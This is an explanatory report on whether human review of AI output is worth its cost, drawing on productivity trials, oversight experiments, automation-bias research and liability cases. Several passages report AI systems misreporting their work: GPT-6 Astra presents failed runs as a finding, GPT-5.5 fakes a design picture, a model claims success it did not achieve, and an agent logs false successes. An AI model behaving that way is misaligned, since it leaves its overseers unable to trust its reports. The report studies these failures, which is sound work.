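These programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The people best able to find mistakes in the AI's code may therefore also gain the least from having it write the code, which is a problem for a firm that wants careful checking.

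### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It covered more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Estimated effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

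Both later estimates are consistent with AI making no difference. But METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to two hours each, so it reduces the total by 24%. If the programmer keeps the two tasks that benefit most out of a trial, the trial will measure a reduction of only 10%.

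METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants found it hard to say how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent was running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post that reanalysed the data, estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. METR considers the trial only very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

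People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial, in which programmers overestimated their speed by about 50%. If the survey's respondents did the same, they were really working about twice as fast as without AI, which is still a large gain. Nobody knows whether people have become better at judging their own speed since that trial.

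### What company records show

Trials of individual programmers miss some of the work of checking AI-written code, because a colleague may have to review it and a customer may find the bug. Company records cover more of this work. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of data on 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

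| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Failures in live systems per month | +58% |
| Failures in live systems per pull request | +243% |

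Review time includes the time a pull request spends waiting for a reviewer, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people spent longer reading code. If a request waits four days for a colleague who then reads it in half an hour, the firm has paid for half an hour of review. The delay may still be expensive. In the tenth of the organisations that recorded releases, developers released new versions 11% less often, so some of the extra code was slow to reach customers.

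Larger pull requests may explain the extra bugs. If each one contains 29% more bugs but changes 51% more lines, bugs per line have fallen by about 15%. Faros AI plans to study this. Customers still encounter more bugs in total, but these figures don't show that AI writes worse code than people do.

The two figures for failures in live systems are hard to reconcile. If monthly failures rose by 58% and each developer merged 16% more pull requests, failures per pull request should have risen by about 36%, not the 243% that Faros AI emphasises, unless the number of developers fell sharply. The two figures may come from different companies, or a few teams that started with almost no failures may have pulled up the average. The 58% figure is safer to use.

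Some of the additional output is probably repair work. Suppose a developer used to complete 100 tasks a quarter, of which 20 were bug fixes. With AI the developer completes 134, of which 31 are bug fixes. Eleven of the 34 extra tasks, about a third of the gain, are therefore bug fixes. Developers also deleted 861% more code for each line they added. Faros AI could not tell whether they were replacing poor AI code or clearing out old programs.

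Faros AI sells software for analysing this kind of data, so it benefits when managers worry about what they can't see. It also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, which leaves out anything that stayed the same. Other things may also have changed at these companies over the two years. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the results mostly describe people who used AI to write code and submitted it themselves.

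Public projects on GitHub, by contrast, at first merged more than half of agents' pull requests without review but only about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Companies may be less careful than public projects, but part of the difference could come from how researchers count reviews. Treude and Baltes point out that some programmers now review code while talking to the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. The Faros AI figure could therefore rise even if somebody had read every line.

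### Projects that turn work away

Open-source projects have an additional problem, because anyone can send them code and the maintainers who review it are often volunteers. Sending a change used to take enough effort to discourage most careless contributors. Agents remove most of that effort, but maintainers still have to read the result. If a contributor spends two minutes on a request that takes a maintainer thirty minutes to reject, the contributor has little reason to stop.

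Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents about how software projects and companies were responding, and 35 of them mentioned a shortage of people to review code. The projects' most common response was to restrict who could contribute. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. The Ladybird web browser accepts code only from its maintainers. The programming language Rust, which had 1,281 open pull requests, allows AI-generated changes only if they are noncritical, well tested and arranged in advance by the contributor.

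These projects refused AI work when there was more than they could check, whereas Catalini and colleagues predicted that firms would use it unchecked. A maintainer gains little from an extra feature and has to deal with its bugs, but a firm under pressure to release a product may accept the work. Refusing work can also turn away future maintainers, since projects find them among their outside contributors. Only two of the 50 documents outlined how strangers could contribute without pull requests, and neither reported that a project had tried it.

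### The price of workslop

Outside software, few offices record who checked a document or what was wrong with it, so researchers have to ask the staff. In August and September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about "workslop," AI output that looks polished but does little to advance the task. Fortune (2025) reported that 40% had encountered it in the previous month. eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop’* reported that they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

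These two amounts agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who received workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to about $22 million a year.

Even the $9 million overstates the damage from AI, because it includes time recipients would have spent on a colleague's work anyway. AB magazine reported that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the annual cost to about $1.6 million.

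The survey's cost estimate doesn't include the time the sender saved, so it can't show whether the company lost overall. If AI saves the sender an hour and the recipient spends an extra 20 minutes on the document, the company gains 40 minutes, but it loses 40 minutes if the document goes to five people who each spend an extra 20 minutes on it.

The figures also rely on people's memories and their guesses about whether a colleague had used AI. BetterUp has an interest in the result because it offers its own training platform as a remedy. The survey is good evidence that office workers often receive AI output they have to repair, but weak evidence about what that costs.

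### Work that is 82% right

AI has improved since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. In November, Kelly Hong tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

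Even with an average of 82%, a firm may be able to use much less than 82% of the work as it stands. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements and the AI has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. Only about 2% of its reports would meet all of them. Someone would have to check each of the other 98% to find out which requirements the AI had missed.

Suppose a person needs ten hours to write the report and six minutes to check each requirement. The table shows how many hours of a person's time the AI's version would take. In the second case, the AI fails on the hardest requirements, which take twice as long as average to fix.

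| | AI meets 65% | AI meets 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking all 20 requirements | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Repairs, if the failures are of average difficulty | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Repairs, if the AI fails on the hardest parts | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Total | 9.0 | 5.6 |

The better model halves the repairs but leaves the checking unchanged. The second case may be more realistic, since Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suspect that the models earned many of their points on easier requirements. For example, the models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at turning them into experiments someone could run.

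One mistake can also spoil everything that follows it. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer would need to know how such experiments go wrong to find this mistake, because checking the arithmetic and the prose would not reveal it. Fixing it means rerunning the experiment.

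Having a second AI check the work might not have helped. Kelly Hong found that the models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so a firm that asked them to choose between the two could end up with the worse version.

Epoch AI's standard is high, so a firm with lower expectations might accept some of the work its graders rejected. In the November test, two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Its staff now use AI for part of that work, and a bad chart is easy to spot and quick to throw away.

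Results from freelance projects can help estimate how much checking a firm can afford. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI's work on such projects with that of paid professionals. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. If a client would pay a professional $1,000 and can't use a failed attempt, trying the AI first saves an average of $158 at the 15.8% rate, compared with $25 at the 2.5% rate, before the costs of using the AI and having someone judge its work.

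If judging the work costs more than that, the client should go straight to the professional. Some failures take a while to discover. The Decoder describes a project in which the model GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a 3D design. A client could discover this only by opening the design file and inspecting the shapes, so one who looked only at the picture would have paid for the work.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

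A client can throw away a bad design, but an agent with access to a live system can do damage before anyone sees its work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a database incident in which a single failure could affect both the live data and the data needed to restore it. A firm in that position can't rely on its backups, however carefully it maintains them. Jarmak points out that telling the agent to be careful doesn't remove its ability to do harm.

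Human approval works better, as long as the agent can't act without it. In some systems, a reviewer can record an objection but the agent can still carry on. This leaves a useful record of who was right, but it doesn't protect the data.

Shi and DiFranzo's advice to check just before a step that is hard to reverse also saves reviewers' time. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a week, of which 20 delete or change live data. Approving all of them at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours. Approving only those 20 would take one hour, even at three minutes each. The reviewer is also more likely to read 20 requests than 2,000. But somebody first has to identify the dangerous actions correctly and keep backups where the agent can't reach them.

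### When checking is cheap

Suppose a programming task takes an hour by hand but five minutes to explain to an agent, which appears to save 55 minutes. The saving left after checking the agent's work depends mainly on the kind of change.

| | Small change with good tests | Large change without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking | 8 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Repairs, averaged over all tasks | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
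| Share of the saving used up | 16% | 85% |

If one large change in 200 also causes a failure that takes 20 hours to fix, that adds an average of six minutes per large change, and the share rises to 96%. If the firm could restore the previous version in ten minutes, the same failures would add an average of three seconds.

Automated tests don't need a person's attention, and they are more reliable than the agent's own report. Jarmak describes a model that submitted its work as finished in every trial but, according to an independent check, had solved the problem in only 44% of them. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. In the early METR work, agents could often get the main function of a program right but left out documentation or tests, so a person still had to notice what was missing.

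Reviewers miss more defects in large changes and take longer to approve them (*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026). A firm can tell its agents to submit smaller changes, which it can test and reverse separately. But a small change to a large program may still be hard to review, because the reviewer has to know what else it affects. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% mentioned existing code outside the change. Such comments were more common in larger projects. The pattern was similar for pull requests written by people, so this part of the reviewing work is not specific to AI.

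Good engineering practices may not be enough to maintain quality when the volume of code grows quickly. Faros AI found that quality declined even in companies that had strong practices before they adopted AI, whereas a 2025 survey by the software research group DORA concluded that such practices offer some protection. Faros AI argues that surveys miss problems that appear later, but its comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. Tests will probably help, but those written for the old volume of work may not be sufficient for the new one.

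Some office work has the same advantages as a small, well-tested change. An accountant can compare an agent's total with the bank balance, and an editor who dislikes a headline can ask for another. Checking uses up most of the gain when there is no such test, the work depends on facts outside the document, and the firm can't reverse a decision based on the work. A company that asks an agent whether to enter a new market needs a reviewer who could have answered the question without the agent, and who may have to repeat much of the research to check the answer.

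## Do the people assigned to check AI catch its mistakes?

A reviewer can have the knowledge and time to find a mistake and still miss it. At the hypothetical support desk, the agent saved money when the reviewer caught 80% of its errors and lost money when the reviewer caught 30%. In recent experiments with AI agents, people caught from about 14% to 65% of the errors, depending on what they were checking and how it was presented to them.

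Psychologists had reason to expect this before AI agents existed. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention came from people with nothing else to do, and most reviewers have other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on two related problems, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means watching a machine too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow wrong advice.

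Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Practice doesn't eliminate complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so a firm can't rely on experience alone to keep its reviewers alert. Complacency appears when reviewers divide their attention between tasks, as when a firm asks a supervisor to approve an agent's refunds while answering calls.

### One operator instead of two

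On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

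Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording, and it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that GM's Cruise used two people. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but found that the single operator still had more to do than before and no colleague to notice a lapse.

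Uber also had a camera pointed at each operator, but its managers rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that, before the Tempe crash, anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved.

Watching some of that video would have been much cheaper than keeping the second operator. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe. If each drove for ten hours a day, a second operator in every car would have added 400 hours of paid work a day, while watching a random 2% of the video would have taken eight hours. Reviewers would probably have quickly noticed an operator who looked at a phone throughout her trips, but they could not have prevented a crash by watching the video the next day.

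Uber had also weakened the car's other protections, which made it more dependent on human attention even as it paid for less of it. It switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking during tests, and its own system was designed not to brake hard if braking could not prevent a crash, only reduce its force. In those cases Uber relied on the operator.

People can evidently become complacent well before a machine is reliable. Uber was testing the car because it was unfinished, and operators told investigators that they often encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The car had also been driving itself for only 19 minutes, so a long, uneventful watch can't fully explain the operator's distraction.

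When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car. It also installed a system that chimed and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds, and it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. These changes addressed the causes the NTSB had identified, but we can't tell from one crash how much each would help.

### Why people try less when the AI is better

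Everyone agrees that the operator of a test car should be watching, but a recruiter who uses AI to assess job applications has to decide how much attention each one deserves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argued that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is better, so they may get worse results with a very good system than with a weaker one. The argument resembles incentive collapse, but Dell'Acqua also tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés.

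In one study, recruiters used AI to help judge applicants' mathematical ability. The applicants' real scores were available because their data came from an international test of adult skills, according to Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker AI, who stayed more critical and improved with experience.

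"Blindly" is probably too strong a word for how recruiters followed the better AI. Someone who always follows an AI is exactly as accurate as the AI. Suppose the better system is right 85% of the time and the weaker one 75%. Recruiters with the weaker system would then have to correct more than 40% of its errors, without spoiling any of its right answers, to beat colleagues who always followed the better one. They may have done so, or the recruiters with the better AI may sometimes have overruled it when it was right. In the second case, the firm would have done better if those recruiters had paid even less attention. The answer to the question in Collins' title, whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel, depends on how well the AI would have done by itself.

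Accepting too many of an AI's answers can be a rational choice. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person accepts the AI's answer when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − (cost of effort / amount at stake)

The amount at stake is the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer earns 6p, a wrong answer costs nothing and working out the answer takes effort worth 1p, people would accept an AI's answer even if it were about 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. Someone who would be right 80% of the time would accept the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time. If a right answer earned £1, that gap would shrink to one point.

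The experiment gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. They could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. One group earned money only for right answers. A second group also earned a bonus for each right answer they worked out themselves. A third group could earn a larger bonus for this, but only on photographs where the AI was unsure. The maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

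| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The targeted bonus helped most where people usually beat the AI, but it also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs finished gives 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without any bonus. These totals are approximate because the published accuracy figures give some participants more weight than others. A firm using the targeted bonus on a fixed number of cases would get slightly more of them right but pay for about 7% more time.

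The experiment probably also overstates how many people cheated to earn the bonus. In the group with a bonus on every photograph, people chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time. The rate was 17% in the group without a bonus, where people had nothing to gain by pretending, so some people must have reached the same answer as the AI honestly.

### Checking an agent's work

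The HBS AI Institute at Harvard has since connected Dell'Acqua's study to the oversight of AI agents. But the recruiters in the study had one recommendation to consider for each applicant, while an agent may visit a dozen websites before it answers. Its overseer usually gets a trace, a record of the steps the agent took.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser while its user watches, corrects it or does something else.

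In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting recipes in five of ten, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

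The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were.

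Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan, such as visiting the museum's website, finding the ticket prices and adding them up, and still read the wrong price. The flowchart encouraged participants to accept wrong answers by making the plan clearer and the details harder to see.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked a checklist to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows below.

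| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants accepted two right answers they would otherwise have rejected; they caught no more errors. They found errors faster, but also became more confident when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display contributed to this by putting a green tick beside each requirement for which the agent had recorded success, even if the record was false.

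With so few people, the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. But catching 13 of 24 errors, or 54%, would reduce the support desk's saving from $2.04 a case to about $0.58. Real reviewers might do worse, because these participants knew they were there to check and half of what they saw was wrong. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Several participants also said they wouldn't check as carefully in everyday life.

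### What people do when nobody is testing them

Records of ordinary use show how often people step in, but not how many errors they miss. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

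Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so some people may have switched off a default that never suited them. Their trust may also be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

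The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it seems. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so turning off approvals would raise the number of interruptions even if the user paid no more attention. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. People who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so those who remained had more reason than most to trust it.

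The newsletter Resilient Cyber also mentions that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate is weak evidence of carelessness unless somebody knows how many requests should have been refused. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9% of requests.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic published the result while making its automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Paid testers may also worry less about damage than people working on their own files. Still, the command was meant to be easy to recognise as dangerous, and about 910 testers approved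 it.

A user who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests has to spend a lot of time on approvals to stop one. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to approve, the user stops one dangerous request for about every 7,350 reviewed, which takes about ten hours.

Reviewing only the steps that are hard to reverse, as Shi and DiFranzo advise, could work much better. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A user who reviewed only those would get eight requests per thousand actions. Suppose the one dangerous action in each thousand is always among the eight, and spending two minutes on each request raises the catch rate to 80%. The user would stop one dangerous action for every 20 minutes of review. But the 0.8% is an estimate by Anthropic's own AI,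 which had access to only part of what each customer had built.

### Right numbers from the wrong method

Some mistakes don't show up in either the final answer or the list of approvals. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them.

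That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the agent's numbers fell within the range the laboratory accepted. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent did the work. With another group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. A firm that checks only results may therefore conclude that an agent is reliable when it has been lucky.

Auditing means reconstructing the work after the agent has finished, as the scientists did here, and it can take longer than the task. Passi and Singh mention a system in which five agents worked together to find which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute, and the reader would still have to decide which messages mattered.

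Monitoring, or watching while the agent works, leaves time to prevent damage, but the overseer has to understand events as they happen. The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick test for one task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong and there is no point checking later steps.

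Some errors don't show up in the graph. One programming language used in such work numbers a video's first frame 0, and another numbers it 1. If an agent overlooks the difference, it attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the graph still looks normal. Ryo's test is useful because it takes seconds and catches large errors, but finding small ones like this requires someone who knows that the two languages count differently.

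The third practice is steering, which means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. People in the laboratory disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. With short instructions, the agent chose its own method, sometimes badly. Writing detailed ones meant doing part of the scientist's job in advance, so the agent would save less time if every user had to write them. In one small test, detailed instructions slightly improved the agent's performance but made it more expensive to run.

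Passi and Singh conclude that people can step in effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. A pause button alone doesn't give them that understanding or visibility. Passi and Singh advise deployers to give overseers dedicated time and training, and to decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo the work. Without that authority, overseers may be blamed for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

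This evidence comes mainly from one laboratory that was looking for failures, so it can't show how common they are. But it helps explain why participants in the Microsoft studies struggled. They had plenty of information about what the agent had done, but little help deciding which part of it to doubt.

### When a check makes the result worse

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In 2024, Vaccaro and co-authors combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

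The cost formula for the support desk left out this kind of mistake. Let f be the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. As before, p is the AI's error rate and d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The review makes the results more accurate only if:

p × d > (1 − p) × f

As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more right answers they could wrongly change. The table shows the largest share of right answers a reviewer can wrongly change before the review does more harm than good.

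| AI error rate | Reviewer catches 80% of errors | Reviewer catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 4% | 3.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.15% |

A review can make decisions more accurate and still not be worth paying for. At the support desk, where the agent errs in 4% of cases, suppose the good reviewer also changes 2% of the agent's correct decisions to wrong ones, and each of these costs $150, as a missed error does. That adds $2.88 a case and raises the total from $3.96 to $6.84, more than the $6.50 it costs to have no review. The reviewer would still correct more errors than they introduce, but the savings would be less than the $2 a case that the review costs.

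False alarms may matter more than missed errors when an AI is usually right. In the third Microsoft study, participants using the ordinary display rejected two of the 24 right answers. If reviewers did the same with 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong, they would reject 80 right answers and 22 wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer is less harmful than replacing it with a wrong one, because the reviewer may only waste time redoing the work. The new display could still be more useful than its unchanged catch rate suggests if it prevents false alarms, but two rejected answers are too few to tell whether it does.

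Despite the average result in Vaccaro's analysis, firms may have reason to keep a human reviewer even when the AI is more accurate overall. A reviewer who is worse on most cases may still be better on a recognisable few, as participants were with some of the distorted photographs. A support worker might add nothing to routine refunds but know that a particular customer's bank often reports payments late. The firm gains by sending that worker only the cases where such knowledge matters. Many experiments also measure only accuracy, so they can miss the value of a reviewer who makes several small mistakes but stops one catastrophic action.

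The reviewer's advantage may not last, however. In the 2025 colonoscopy study that Bauer cites, experienced doctors working without AI found growths in 60 fewer patients per thousand examinations after AI was introduced, a decline of about a fifth. Changes in the doctors' patients or workload could explain some of the decline. The study measured how well doctors found growths themselves, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would notice the AI's mistakes. But if their skill did decline, a hospital that measured its doctors' skill before introducing AI would overestimate how much protection they provide later.

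A firm can measure its own reviewers by giving them decisions it already knows to be right or wrong, and it should include both kinds. At the support desk, review is worth its cost only if the good reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 1.8% of right decisions. To be 95% confident of that, the firm would need to mix about 170 right decisions into the reviewer's cases and find that the reviewer changed none of them.

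## Who pays for the mistakes, and which rules change that?

A firm may decide not to employ reviewers even when it knows exactly how many errors they catch, because somebody else pays for most of the damage. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide which accounts to freeze for suspected fraud, and the agent is wrong in 0.5% of cases. Reviewing each decision costs $2 and catches 80% of the errors, and each caught error costs $8 to fix. A missed error costs the bank $150 in complaints and lost business, but the total cost, including the customer's losses, is $2,000, because a customer who cannot use the account may miss a rent payment or lose a home purchase.

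| Per case | Counting only the bank's losses | Counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the errors that review catches | $0.57 | $7.97 |
| Cost of review | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Gain from review | −$1.43 | +$5.97 |

The bank therefore drops the review. Over 100,000 cases it saves about $143,000, and its customers lose another $740,000.

The bank would keep the reviewer if each missed error cost it about $508, which is $358 more than now but still less than the whole loss. If customers could claim their $1,850 from the bank, one in five would have to succeed to raise the bank's cost by that much.

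### An airline answers for its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. That was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the correct rule. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the airline refused him a refund.

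In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In terms of the cost formula, the airline could not pass the cost of verification on to its passengers.

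Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal's own figures add up to C$670.88 in damages, so its two addition errors cost Moffatt C$20.

The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. The ruling leaves deployers some defences. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so a firm that could show it had tested its chatbot properly might have won. Air Canada also argued that its contract with passengers protected it, but failed because it never produced the relevant terms.

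The award is also too small to change much by itself. If a chatbot misleads 100 passengers in the same way and only one files a claim, the airline pays about C$6.50 in damages per mistake.

### Making benefit claimants do the checking

The governments of Australia and Michigan, using systems called Robodebt and MiDAS, made members of the public prove that a computer was wrong about them. Both systems followed rules that people had written, so neither was an AI agent. But both governments cut human review from decisions whose errors mainly harmed other people.

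Australia's welfare department had long compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) gives this history in its overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

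Unless the recipient supplied better information, the system spread the employer's income figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose a woman had no income for 13 fortnights and received benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. She was entitled to all her benefits. But averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have claimed too much.

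Disproving such a debt could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The department also left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people to respond online. In pilots, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which equalled the number of files its staff had reviewed in a year.

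The department had good reason to expect mistakes. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but a private firm with that result would have had trouble defending a decision to skip review.

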